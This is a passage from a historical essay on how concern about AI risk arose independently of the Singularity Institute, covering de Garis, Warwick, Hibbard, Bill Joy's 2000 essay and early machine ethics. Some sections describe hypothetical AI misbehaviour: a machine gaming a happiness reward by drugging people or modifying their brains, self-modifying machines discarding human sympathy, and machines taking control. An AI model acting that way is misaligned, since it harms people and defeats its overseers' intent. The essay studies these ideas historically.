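The method has three drawbacks for tracing origins. First, it sorts authors by keyword rather than by membership of the network. The safety keywords include "loss of control" and "autonomous systems", so a roboticist who has never heard of LessWrong could count as a safety researcher. Second, co-authorship doesn't capture reading, which is how many people first meet an argument. Third, the rule excluding anyone with only one paper removed 78 per cent of authors. That is reasonable for studying collaboration, but it would exclude someone who published one warning and moved on.

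Because the map starts late, it also omits people who had retired or lost interest by 2020. If two people became worried separately in 1999 and wrote a paper together in 2022, the map would show only that they worked together. A map of the network in 2000 would need sources from around that year, such as mailing-list archives, conference programmes and the acknowledgements in papers.

### The TESCREAL bundle

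AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and philosopher Émile Torres proposed a still wider grouping in 2024. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, summarises their argument that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI go back to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.

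Torres spent ten years in what they now call the TESCREAL movement, and much of their work there was on AI safety. They told Hendrix that AI safety "emerged directly out of the TESCREAL movement" and that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI did too. They also said that without these ideologies people would almost certainly not be talking about AGI now.

Some of this can be checked against evidence. For instance, dated records could support or undermine Torres's claim that two of DeepMind's founders had a fairly long history in the movement before they started the company.

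Belief alone should not make a person a member of the network. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan defines singularitarianism as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future, which is roughly the first of the five claims with a time frame added. If everyone who believes this counted as a member, an independent arrival would be impossible by definition. I. J. Good would count as a member from 1965, decades before anyone named the movement. The single-origin account would then be true whatever the documents showed, so it would be of no use in explaining the history.

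Gebru and Torres could answer that they are describing a tradition of people, meetings and money as well as beliefs, and that they mainly want to explain why companies are trying to build AGI. A wide grouping may well help explain that, and Brennan accepts that the grouping reflects something real. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths, but both assume that AI will greatly shape the future.

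Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats people who accept one of the seven ideas as if they accepted all of them, when an effective altruist may worry about AI without being a transhumanist. Someone could also have taken the ideas from different sources, such as life extension from the extropians and the worry about badly chosen machine goals from Wiener.

Extending the family tree further back makes the problem worse. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper, the first wave of eugenics began with Francis Galton, who also objected that Tylor's societies might share ancestors. If a link through Galton is enough to connect two people, hardly any two educated people in the English-speaking world have separate intellectual origins.

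For people who became worried after about 2005, the middle boundary is the most useful, as long as each contact is dated. The Singularity Institute did not exist before 2000, so a link from that period to the extropians or the Foresight Institute is better treated as a sign of a possible common source. Between 2000 and about 2005, a person could have got the argument from Yudkowsky, from Bostrom, or from the older circles whose work both had read, and contact with each needs separate evidence.

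## Researchers who warned alone: Hugo de Garis, Kevin Warwick and Bill Hibbard

In June 1989, eleven years before the Singularity Institute was founded, Hugo de Garis published a warning about machines far more intelligent than people. He was an Australian doctoral student in Brussels who evolved simulated neural networks of at most 16 neurons for his thesis. Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading published his warning in 1997, and Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin published his in 2001. None of them had the support of an organisation devoted to the subject.

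### De Garis's early articles

In *What If AI Succeeds?*, an article for *AI Magazine*, de Garis (1989) predicted that within one human generation computers would have as many artificial neurons as a brain has real ones, and that within two, AI researchers would know how to use them. He called such a machine an "artilect", short for artificial intellect, and expected global politics to center on whether people or artilects should be the dominant species. He called for a world conference on the question.

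He gave more of his reasoning in *The 21st. Century Artilect*, dated May 1989 and published in a philosophy journal the next year. De Garis (1990) compared AI researchers to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, few of whom had thought hard about where splitting the uranium atom might lead. Unlike an atomic bomb, an artilect would be intelligent and could redesign itself. The smarter it became, the faster and better it would do so, until people seemed to it as mice seem to us.

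De Garis thought this self-improvement would be partly a matter of chance. Every design has some top-level structures with no higher structure to evaluate them, so a machine that changes them has no standard for telling whether the change is good. It may have to try changes and keep whatever survives, as evolution does. People could build sympathy for human beings into the first artilects, but later changes might remove it. In a shortage of materials, the artilects might then decide to get rid of "the 'hungriest' of the inferior species". Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, would not help with machines that alter themselves at random.

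De Garis's machine is dangerous because it may not keep the goal somebody gave it, which is a specific reason to expect loss of control. This is nearly the opposite of the reason in Bostrom's paperclip story, where the danger is that the machine does keep its goal. One can object that a very intelligent machine would see the danger of gambling with its own values and refuse. But de Garis's view does fit his work, which was evolving networks by random mutation and selection.

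De Garis's reference list includes the AI researchers Donald Michie and David Waltz and popular books by Christopher Evans and Pamela McCorduck, but neither Good nor Moravec. But the article's subtitle refers to "the Ultra Intelligent Machine", which is almost exactly Good's phrase, and the article describes the same runaway redesign that Good did. De Garis also called it naive to expect artilects to obey with "docility", the condition Good had attached to his optimism. He had probably met Good's argument, perhaps in one of the popular books. If so, he shared a source with Yudkowsky and Bostrom, but the part of his argument about random self-modification looks original.

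If the network is defined broadly, it already existed in 1989, but there is no sign that de Garis had dealings with the Foresight Institute or the extropians. The earliest known link is an August 1997 post to the extropians' email list, *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, in which Finney (1997) told the list about an interview de Garis had given to *Wired* and compared his views with Moravec's. The network gave him little attention after that. The timeline of early ideas that Muehlhauser posted as lukeprog runs to 1993 and has no entry for de Garis.

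### The argument of *The Artilect War*

De Garis developed the argument into a book, *The Artilect War* (2005), which starts from computing power. In a later summary, he assumed that chips would keep shrinking until about 2020, when a single atom could store one bit. An object that fits in the hand would hold about 10²⁴ bits. He also assumed that each atom could switch in a millionth of a billionth of a second, and put the object's total speed at roughly 10⁴⁰ bits per second (his figures multiply to 10³⁹).

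De Garis assumed that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each connected to 10⁴ others, and that each connection carries at most 10 bits per second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits per second. The hand-held artilect would be about 10²⁴ times faster than a brain, and one the size of an asteroid 10³⁶ times faster. No such memory had reached the market by the end of 2020. But the rest of his argument would work just as well if the machines were only a thousand times faster than people.

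De Garis accepted that speed alone is not intelligence. The supercomputers of 2008 came close to his figure for the brain's speed, but he said they were far from intelligent by human standards. He expected neuroscientists to learn how brains work by using robots the size of molecules, and brain builders to then copy the design. In a draft of the book, de Garis (2001) answered people who doubted that a machine could ever think by pointing to pregnancy, in which molecules from a woman's food become an intelligent, conscious creature. He argued that this showed it could be done, and he thought science would learn how sooner or later.

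The politics begins with household robots. People buy them, replace them every few years with cleverer ones, and notice that the gap between the robots and themselves is closing. By then the industry is too profitable to stop, and the United States and China each fear that the other will build the more intelligent soldiers. Two camps form:

- Cosmists want to build artilects, almost as a religious duty. To them one artilect is worth a trillion trillion human beings, and they accept the risk that it will exterminate humanity.
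- Terrans want to forbid artilects. They don't claim to know that artilects would be hostile, only that nobody can be sure, and that the risk is zero only if nobody builds one.

In de Garis's scenario, war breaks out because the Terrans have to strike before artilects exist, after which they can no longer win. They think killing some millions of Cosmists is justified if it saves billions of people. The Cosmists foresee this and will have armed themselves. To estimate the deaths, de Garis extended a curve through the Napoleonic wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million), and got "gigadeath", his term for billions of deaths, by the late 21st century.

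In this scenario billions of people die before any machine has harmed anybody. The artilects need not be hostile, so long as enough people believe they might be. Unlike Yudkowsky and Bostrom, who feared what the machine would do, de Garis mainly feared a war between people over it. He wrote in 2001 that he was the only one predicting such a war. This supports his originality, but it also means that he can't simply be counted among those who share the network's concern.

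His curve is weak evidence because it rests on three wars and can at best be used to predict how many people a great war would kill, not whether one will happen. De Garis also relied on votes he held after lectures. He had expected about one listener in ten to side with the Cosmists, but usually found the audience split roughly evenly. However, raising a hand commits a listener to nothing, and people who attend lectures on godlike machines may be unusually keen on them. The war would also happen only if every compromise failed. De Garis had proposed one himself in 1990, which was to send the Cosmists to build their artilects on a distant planet, though he thought some Terrans would fear the artilects' return.

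De Garis sided with those who wanted to build artilects. "Deep down, I'm a Cosmist", he wrote in the draft. He compared a ban to aliens visiting Earth three billion years ago and preventing bacteria from ever evolving into anything larger, which would have meant no people and no Beethoven. He raised the alarm so that humanity could stop the Cosmists if most people wanted to, but he kept building artificial brains because he thought near-human intelligence was decades away and useful robots would come first. He also enjoyed publicity. In the 1980s he had campaigned in the European media for men's liberation, which he said had taught him how to push a new ideology.

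De Garis's first documented work with Goertzel was in March 2008, when de Garis (2008) published his summary of *The Artilect War* in AGI conference proceedings that Goertzel co-edited. De Garis had by then been writing about artilects for nineteen years. The two later edited a special issue of a journal on artificial brains, according to a biography on Singularity Weblog.

### Warwick's forecast

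*March of the Machines* (Warwick, 1997) came out on 6 March 1997. According to the publisher's description, Warwick had already built robots with the brain power of a wasp, would soon build one with that of a cat, and thought robots could be as intelligent as humans within ten years. He thought machines might then treat people as people now treat animals, and he wanted an urgent treaty against their proliferation.

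The next day he made the case in a Times Higher Education article, *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997). He wrote that humans dominated other animals but had no reason to assume they would keep that position, and that they were hastening their own end. His later book *QI* explained his reasons more clearly. According to *Slaves of the machines*, a review in Times Higher Education, he argued that intelligence let people dominate other species, that computers are improving faster than brains, and that machines will therefore overtake people and enslave them.

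Warwick's step from machines being more intelligent than people to machines ruling them is doubtful. People keep cattle because they want milk and meat, but a machine could be much cleverer than a person without wanting anything. The comparison with animals does not explain where a machine's ambitions would come from. De Garis at least had an answer, which was that machines that evolve by selection may come to care about their own survival. Warwick's timetable was also wrong, since no robot was anywhere near human intelligence by 2007.

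Warwick got plenty of attention. Salon (1999) took his warning seriously enough to compare it with the film *The Matrix*, in which computers enslave humanity, and counted him among the futurists the British media quoted most. Andrew (1999), who reviewed a revised edition called *In the Mind of the Machine* for the cybernetics journal *Kybernetes*, wrote that Warwick's robot demonstrations had aroused wide international interest. The review of *QI* remarked, however, that he had found it harder to persuade people that computers would soon take over.

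Warwick and de Garis were not allies either. According to Transhumanism Wiki's *Hugo de Garis*, Warwick called de Garis's prospect a "hellish nightmare" of the kind seen in the *Terminator* films. This is a little odd, because Warwick's publisher had advertised his book as showing how the Terminator could become reality. They also disagreed about the remedy. Warwick had surgeons connect implants to his nervous system, and in *I, Cyborg* he explored whether people could avoid obsolescence by merging with machines. De Garis thought this naive. He estimated that a grain of sugar could hold trillions of times the computing capacity of a brain, so a person who added one would be an artilect with a human face, and the Terrans would hate it as much as any other artilect.

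### Hibbard's happy machines

Hibbard normally wrote about visualisation, the display of data as images. He turned to AI in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column for the journal *Computer Graphics*, because the inventor Ray Kurzweil had given a popular talk at the field's main conference. Kurzweil forecast intelligent machines within about thirty years, while Hibbard expected them within about a hundred years. In the preface to his book draft *Götterdämmerung*, Hibbard (2001) called their arrival a great opportunity with real dangers and wished that he could live to take part in it.

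Like de Garis, Hibbard rejected Asimov's laws, but for a different reason. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes in them as a lawyer would. Learning machines need values that reward some behaviour and discourage the rest, so he proposed giving them love for human beings. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire this ability into more intelligent machines, which would find human happiness rewarding and unhappiness unpleasant. These machines would also learn to predict people's future happiness and would take health and wealth into account.

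Hibbard saw that a machine told to maximise average happiness might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. He therefore wanted it to value each person separately, as a mother values each of her children, and to have no interests of its own. He hoped government regulation would require all of this.

Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's proposal would be fatal, and argued with him about it on the SL4 list in December 2002 (Yudkowsky, 2002). The dispute grew in May 2003, when *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) attacked the Singularity Institute for neglecting politics. Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help. Hibbard replied that his case for regulation rested on how likely unsafe AI was without it.

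On 29 May Yudkowsky argued that, under the happiness proposal, a machine rewarded for happy faces and voices could earn its reward by giving people "euphoride", apparently his name for a drug that makes people happy, or by replacing humanity with vast numbers of tiny mannequins. The machine would seem to work perfectly until it was powerful enough to do either. In a later book chapter he replaced the mannequins with smiley faces and asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with molecular pictures of them.

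The next day Hibbard answered that a machine stupid enough to be content with mannequins would not be intelligent. A baby, he argued, starts with simple pleasures such as warmth and milk, which grow into love for its mother as its mind develops. An intelligent machine would likewise connect happiness with family, freedom and useful work. He added that he loved to hear happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. In *Reply to AIRisk*, his response to the chapter, he pointed out that even simple neural networks can learn to tell a smiley face from a human one.

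This answers only part of the objection. If the machine mistakes dolls for people, a better recogniser will fix the mistake. But the machine's reward depends on what the recogniser registers, not on whether anyone is happy. It could understand that a doll has no feelings and still get its reward from making dolls. A child's values may grow in the way Hibbard described because of how human brains work, and nobody has shown that a machine's values must grow the same way. Hibbard replied, fairly, that the same objection applies to any goal defined by things a machine can observe. The institute's own guidelines avoided the problem by leaving words such as "friendly" so vague that a designer could read anything into them.

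In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (September 2012), Hibbard conceded that the machine would earn more reward by modifying people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the point to a 2005 book by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and to a paper Daniel Dewey gave at the 2011 AGI conference, and called the smiley-face argument "moot".

The error Hibbard admitted is very close to the one Yudkowsky had pointed out in his remark about the drug, which Hibbard had read and answered nine years earlier. He may have forgotten the remark, or needed to see the point in Hutter's mathematics before it convinced him. His note credits other people with an objection that Yudkowsky had put to him first. If the emails had not survived, Hibbard's change of mind would have looked independent of the Singularity Institute.

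Hibbard most likely reached his original concern through Kurzweil, Joy and Moravec, and met the network afterwards. The column cites those three and Asimov, but not Yudkowsky or the institute, and it summarises a book draft that was already online. Because it appeared after the institute was founded, its date can't rule out influence. Hibbard traced his interest to an AI course he took in 1969, but he was looking back three decades later, and he remembered thinking only that such machines would have a dramatic impact, not that they would be dangerous.

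Unlike Warwick, Hibbard then stayed in contact with the network. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey whose first author worked at MIRI, cited eight of his pieces from 2001 to 2012. It also described a machine that changes people's brains so that their desires are easy to satisfy, the failure Hibbard had come to acknowledge.

### What each of them believed, and when

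The three agreed that machines would overtake people and on little else. The dates are those of publication.

| Claim | De Garis | Warwick | Hibbard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines may exceed human intelligence | 1989 | 1997 | 2001 |
| People could lose control of them | 1990 | 1997 | 2001 |
| This could end humanity | 1990 | Unclear: he stressed enslavement | Unclear: he spoke of danger and some deaths |
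| There is a specific reason to expect it | 1990: random self-modification | 1997, but only a general one: intelligence brings dominance | 2001: badly chosen values |
| Research that starts now could help | No: he wanted public debate | No: he wanted a treaty | 2001 |
| Contact with the network by then | None known | None known | None known; first documented in December 2002 |

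## Agreement through shared sources: Bill Joy's essay of 2000

The writers Hibbard cited in his 2001 column included Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had helped create Berkeley's version of the Unix operating system. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy warned that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could lead to human extinction. He wanted people to give up some of the research.

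The essay appeared too early for the Singularity Institute to be its source. *Wired* dated it April 2000, but John Markoff (2000) reported that the issue went on sale on Monday 13 March. The day before, Joel Garreau wrote in the Washington Post that Joy had worked on the essay for six months. Yudkowsky and his co-founders set up the institute on 27 July, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky himself is harder to rule out by date, because he had posted to the extropians' list in the 1990s and published "The Singularitarian Principles" on 1 January 2000, when Joy was probably still writing.

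### Kurzweil, Kaczynski, Moravec and Drexler

Joy traced his unease to one conversation. In the autumn of 1998 he and Ray Kurzweil spoke at Telecosm, a technology conference. Joy was sitting in the hotel bar with the philosopher John Searle when Kurzweil came over, and Kurzweil and Searle resumed an argument from a panel Joy had missed. Kurzweil said technology would improve faster and faster and people would become robots or merge with them. Searle answered that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Joy had considered such talk science fiction, but he took it seriously this time because he respected Kurzweil's record as an inventor.

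Kurzweil gave Joy part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The passage that troubled Joy most supposes that machines can do everything better than people, and considers two cases. In the first, the machines make their own decisions. People let machines decide more and more because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated for people to run and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. This happens without anyone handing the machines power or the machines seizing it. In the second case, people stay in control, but a small elite runs the large systems and no longer needs anyone else's work. The elite might kill everyone else or keep them in comfort, like pets.

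Readers of Kurzweil's book learn only on the next page that Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs killed three people over 17 years and badly injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist. Joy called the bombings criminally insane but "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

In his first case, Kaczynski gives a real argument that people could lose control of machines, without assuming a hostile machine or an intelligence explosion. Like Good, he doubted that people could turn off the power, but for a different reason. Good thought a machine might win over its operators, while Kaczynski thought the operators would keep it running because they could not live without it.

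Joy then read *Robot*, a new book by Hans Moravec. Moravec wrote that northern mammals with slightly more effective bodies wiped out almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years after a land bridge joined North and South America. He thought robots would do the same to people in a completely free market. Robot-run industries would compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and drive the price of necessities beyond what any human could pay. Taxes on the robots' output might support people in style, perhaps for a long while, but Moravec expected the robots to succeed us eventually.

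Joy flew to Los Angeles to discuss these ideas with Danny Hillis, the computer designer whose judgement he trusted most. Hillis said that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

Joy had known Eric Drexler's work for much longer. He read *Engines of Creation*, Drexler's book on nanotechnology, in the mid-1980s and found it soothing, because Drexler promised that most problems would eventually be solved. In October 1989 he spoke at the Foresight Institute's first nanotechnology conference and told the audience that scientists could not ignore the ethical issues. Physicists then persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, at least not soon, and he turned to other subjects.

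In the summer of 1999 the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told Joy that circuits built from single molecules had become practical. Joy had expected chips to stop improving at their usual rate around 2010. He now thought they could continue for another thirty years, doubling in power about every eighteen months, which would make the computers of 2030 a million times as powerful as those of 2000. He also reread Drexler's book, and was dismayed to find how little he remembered of a long section on dangers. That section describes the accident that nanotechnologists call "gray goo", in which tiny self-copying machines spread like pollen and reduce all life to dust. Joy's lapse resembles the forgetting that Merton described, except that Joy noticed it when he reread the book.

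### The argument for giving up research

Joy built his case in four steps:

1. Robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines can copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one self-copying machine can become many, so a small accident or attack may keep spreading.
2. Knowledge is enough to misuse them. For a long time, anyone who wanted a nuclear weapon needed rare materials and closely guarded information. The new technologies would need neither, nor large facilities, so a few people could cause destruction on a scale that had previously taken a state.
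3. Defences will not save us. Drexler had proposed a shield of nanomachines to act as an immune system for the planet, but Joy thought the shield might attack the living things it was meant to protect. Moving into space would abandon most people, and the danger might follow those who left.
4. People should therefore stop developing the most dangerous technologies, which means limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Joy called this "relinquishment".

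Joy cited biological weapons as a precedent, because the United States had given them up unilaterally before the treaty of 1972. He wanted inspections, an ethical oath for scientists and engineers, and whistle-blowers. He did not expect researchers to stop without such pressure, because the physicists at Los Alamos had kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany surrendered.

The second step makes the fourth much harder to carry out. If knowledge is all anyone needs, inspectors have little to look for, and Joy pointed out that ideas, unlike uranium, can be copied freely. He admitted that inspection would have to be on an unprecedented scale and would take away some of people's privacy.

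The second step also fits germs much better than AI. A lone fanatic with the recipe for a plague is an obvious danger, but in Moravec's scenario the robots come from large competing industries, and in Kaczynski's nobody needs bad intentions. The essay's best-known argument is therefore mostly about biology and nanotechnology, and Joy took most of what he wrote about AI from other people. His own contribution came from his work. He had spent his career trying to make software reliable, with less success than he wanted, and doubted that anyone would do better with a successor species. He had also seen how easily messages multiply out of control on a computer network.

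### Books that the extropians also read

Ben Goertzel's essay *The Extropian Creed* lists Moravec, Drexler, Kurzweil and Kevin Kelly of *Wired* among the well-known figures behind extropianism. So Joy took most of his material from three writers the extropians admired and published it in *Wired*, which also had links to the extropians. Kaczynski was not an extropian, but Joy found Kaczynski's argument in Kurzweil's book.

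Kurzweil and Moravec may not count as two separate sources. A text from the webcast of a later debate, reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *controversial spiritual robots debate now online*, described their 1999 books as having come out "independently" but offered no evidence. Moravec had been making similar forecasts in print since 1988, so Kurzweil had had a decade to read them.

Yudkowsky also had ties to Drexler's circle. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* calls him a "Senior Associate", and in May 2000 he rushed out a paper on AI design in time for a Foresight gathering. Joy and Yudkowsky therefore shared an institution as well as some books, though Joy's known visit was more than ten years earlier.

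Max More, the philosopher who led the Extropy Institute, was sure that Joy had not read the extropians themselves. In the institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, dated 7 May 2000, More complained that Joy had never contacted them and that a little research would have shown him that extropians had already addressed "explosively evolving, unfriendly AI". His complaint is fairly good evidence, because he had every reason to claim such a famous reader if he could. However, he was careless about other details. He wrote that Joy had overheard Kurzweil talking to Moravec, when it was Searle, and that Joy showed no sign of having read the people who worked on these issues, when Joy had discussed two of Drexler's books. Before reading the essay, More had also told the extropians' list that he and Joy were both on a private *Wired* email list, but nobody has shown what Joy read there before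 2000.

The wording supports More. Joy worried about competition, dependence and bad engineering, and wrote nothing about "Friendly" AI or about giving a machine the right goals, which were Yudkowsky's main subjects.

Joy therefore came to his concern independently of the Singularity Institute, but his agreement with the extropians on AI comes mostly from shared sources. Unlike Darwin and Wallace, who shared only a premise, Joy found the conclusion already in Moravec's book. By his own account, robots had seemed very far off to him until Kurzweil and Moravec changed his mind, so without them he would probably not have had this worry in 1998. His essay adds little to the evidence that the danger is real, because if they were wrong about what faster computers would bring, he was too.

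### Reactions on the mailing lists

The extropians noticed the essay at once. On 13 March M. E. Smith told their list that much of it resembled Drexler on "engines of destruction", and expected many members to disagree with Joy's view that people should prevent the end of humanity. The member who answered Smith explained that extropians would oppose a mindless gray goo or a plague, but that many accepted that people might change beyond recognition. Some, such as Moravec, would not mind if robots replaced people altogether, and thought of the robots as humanity's children. Extropians could therefore accept Joy's forecast without sharing his view that it was bad.

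Others were annoyed that Joy had come to these concerns so late. Fehlinger (2000), in *Bill Joy*, objected that Joy had compared himself to Einstein, who warned Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939, and wondered whether Joy had "only just now woken up to these possibilities". A member of SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list, forwarded Garreau's story to the list on 12 March. Three weeks later the head of a software company replied that his own firm's technology might be the answer.

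In February 2001, when another extropian suggested that Joy had lost his mind, Yudkowsky answered that the threats were "more or less real" and that only the "remedies" were unworkable. This shows that he knew of Joy's warning and accepted much of it, but not that he learned anything from it. He had already been writing about superintelligence for years.

The Singularity Institute's undated statement about an AI that needs the resources people live on resembles the passage Joy quoted from Moravec's *Robot*. Whoever wrote it could have got the point from Moravec directly, from Joy, or from neither. The clearest influence is Joy's on Hibbard, who was outside the network at the time.

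### The Stanford symposium and the critics

On 1 April 2000 Joy debated several of his sources in public at a Stanford symposium called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?". Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, organised it. Kurzweil, Moravec and Kelly spoke, as did the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, the astronomer Frank Drake, and John Holland and John Koza, who studied programs that evolve. *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (Engelbart, 2000) records that Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute sent the notice to the institute's friends.

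According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, the speakers differed mainly over how long such machines would take to develop. Koza thought that evolving the equivalent of a human mind would need far more computing power. Holland asked Joy, whose argument relied on faster chips, how much operating systems had improved in thirty years. Joy replied that the function of an operating system is fixed. He did better against Merkle, who opposed relinquishment. When Joy asked whether biological weapons favour the attacker or the defender, Merkle said he wasn't sure.

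Kurzweil (2000), the friendliest critic, said in *Promise and Peril* that he shared Joy's concerns and had "played a role in bringing these dangers to Bill's attention", which confirms Joy's account of where his concerns came from. But he thought a ban on a whole field would fail. Nanotechnology is the result of thousands of separate efforts to make things smaller, and a ban would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. It would also deprive patients of treatments. He preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a rule against building machines that can copy themselves in the wild. Merkle had suggested making each machine fetch its copying instructions from a secure central computer.

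Kurzweil was reassured that computer viruses had done less than a thousandth as much damage as computers had done good, and he expected a much stronger response to anything deadly. But people learned to fight computer viruses by surviving many of them, and they might not survive the first deadly nanomachine. His proposals also have a gap on AI. He asked whether people could count on superintelligent robots to stay friendly, but a rule about copying instructions would not keep them friendly.

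The reply from More, an extropian, was harsher. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that promised wealth, health and military power, and that if only the responsible ones did, the others would be left with the weapons. He compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a small sacrifice is worth making to avoid an enormous loss. That reasoning works only if the sacrifice is small and lowers the risk. More thought relinquishment had almost no chance of succeeding and would leave billions of people to die of disease and old age. He also held that survival alone was not enough to live for. Yet he wanted people to think more about how to limit a runaway AI, so on this point he came closer than Joy did to asking for AI safety research.

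In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and Paul Duguid, who studied the social side of technology at Berkeley, objected that Joy had left society out of his predictions. They recalled that in the 1950s enthusiasts had promised a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists had predicted apocalypse. Protesters, regulators, treaties and frightened neighbours then slowed the spread of nuclear power almost to a halt. Genetically modified food had also looked unstoppable until consumers boycotted it. Brown and Duguid accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", skipping the steps in between, as Joy had when he went from a self-copying molecule to a species of robots.

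That last criticism seems right, and Joy's essay does little to fill in the missing steps. But Brown and Duguid's history is less reassuring than they made it sound. The public turned against nuclear power partly because of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and Joy was worried about accidents too large to learn from. Treaties also did not stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Brown and Duguid granted that people often escape a predicted disaster because somebody predicted it, which makes their argument a reason to want more people like Joy. They were also confident that robots, being unable to learn, would lack common sense and fluent language for a long time, and that prediction has aged badly.

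Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to relinquish. In a reply excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he wrote that people still can't agree whether cars were a good thing, so they could hardly judge a technology in advance. He added that faster chips are not necessarily smarter.

### What Joy did next

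Joy wanted a wider discussion, and for about a year he got one. He raised the subject at Aspen Institute forums and on CNN, according to Karin (2000), and proposed that the American Academy of Arts and Sciences take it up alongside its work on arms control. In February 2001, scientific and religious groups in California held a forum that took his essay as its starting point, according to a press report posted to the extropians' list.

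Joy was much less sure what to do about the danger. When Garreau asked how he personally would stop it, Joy said that the people at Sun were tool builders, then added, "I'm trailing off here". He left Sun in 2003 and joined the venture-capital firm Kleiner Perkins in 2005. That October he and Kurzweil wrote an article in the *New York Times* objecting to the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, an example of the small-scale relinquishment that Kurzweil had recommended. Joy did not found a programme of work on AI.

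By 13 March 2000, Joy had stated in print that machines may exceed human intelligence, that people could lose control of them and that this could end humanity. As reasons, he gave Moravec's argument that robots would compete with humans for resources, Kaczynski's argument that people would slowly become dependent on machines, and his own experience of unreliable software. He did not claim that research begun now could make AI safe. His documented contacts with the broad network by then include the Foresight conference in 1989, a 1998 conversation in which Kurzweil gave him part of a manuscript, and a *Wired* email list that he and More were both on. He has no known contact with Yudkowsky.

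## A different problem: how machine ethicists came to autonomous AI

Joy wanted people to stop building some machines. In 2007 Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, answered that research on machines that follow ethical principles might be a more realistic remedy. They worked in machine ethics, a small field that grew out of the practical question of how a robot or a program should behave when nobody is supervising it. The question arises even for machines with little intelligence, and most people in the field showed little interest in superintelligence.

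### From Asimov's laws to a symposium

*A Question of Responsibility* (Waldrop, 1987), the article that gave machine ethics its name, opens with Isaac Asimov, who at twenty had grown tired of stories in which robots destroy their creators and started writing about robots with built-in safeguards. Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should choose those values deliberately. He also hoped that having to explain right and wrong to a computer would help people understand them better.

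In the early 1990s James Gips, a computer scientist at Boston College, asked what top-level instructions a free-ranging robot should have. He rejected Asimov's laws as laws for slaves and instead searched the main theories of ethics for one that a programmer could use.

The most urgent early statement came in 2000, the year the Singularity Institute was founded. In "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent", the philosophers Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser argued that a robot able to do useful things by itself will also be able to do harm. They thought that designing machines that can judge how their actions affect people and animals might be the most important task AI designers face. They considered a moral version of Turing's test, in which a judge compares a machine's conduct with a person's. They doubted that it was strict enough, because people often behave badly and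 few would accept a machine that did the same.

Joanna Bryson and Phil Kime thought the alarm was misdirected. They argued in *Just Another Artifact* (1998) that both the hopes and the fears about AI came from people wrongly identifying with machines. They thought the real threats included people misusing technology.

The American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on machine ethics in the autumn of 2005, and the Andersons edited its papers with the computer scientist Chris Armen. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) wrote that their first reason for the work was "to avert possible harmful behavior from increasingly autonomous machines". In 2007 the Andersons cited as examples South Korea's plan to put a robot in every home by 2010, a driverless vehicle that had crossed 132 miles of desert, and the armed robots that the US Army was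 developing to support its troops. They also had a professional worry that the public might not allow further AI research unless it could trust the results.

Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and Allen went further in *Moral Machines* (2009), predicting that within a few years a computer system acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophe. In 2010 automated trading contributed to a stock market "flash crash", which was the kind of event they had in mind, though not a catastrophe. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the crash alongside defence systems that malfunctioned and killed people. They explain machine ethics as a response to such cases, in which a machine acts before anyone can step in, a danger Wiener had warned of in 1960.

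### Moor's four kinds of agent

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorted machines by how they deal with ethics in a 2006 article, which he later restated in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. He distinguished four kinds:

- An ethical impact agent does good or harm, whatever its designers had in mind. Even a watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. Moor also imagined a program that stores years as two digits. It does its job until 2000, and then starts to mistake new dates for old ones.
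- An implicit ethical agent reacts in a fixed, safe way to certain situations, like a cockpit alarm that warns of an approaching aircraft.
- An explicit ethical agent has general principles and can adjust or interpret them to fit different situations.
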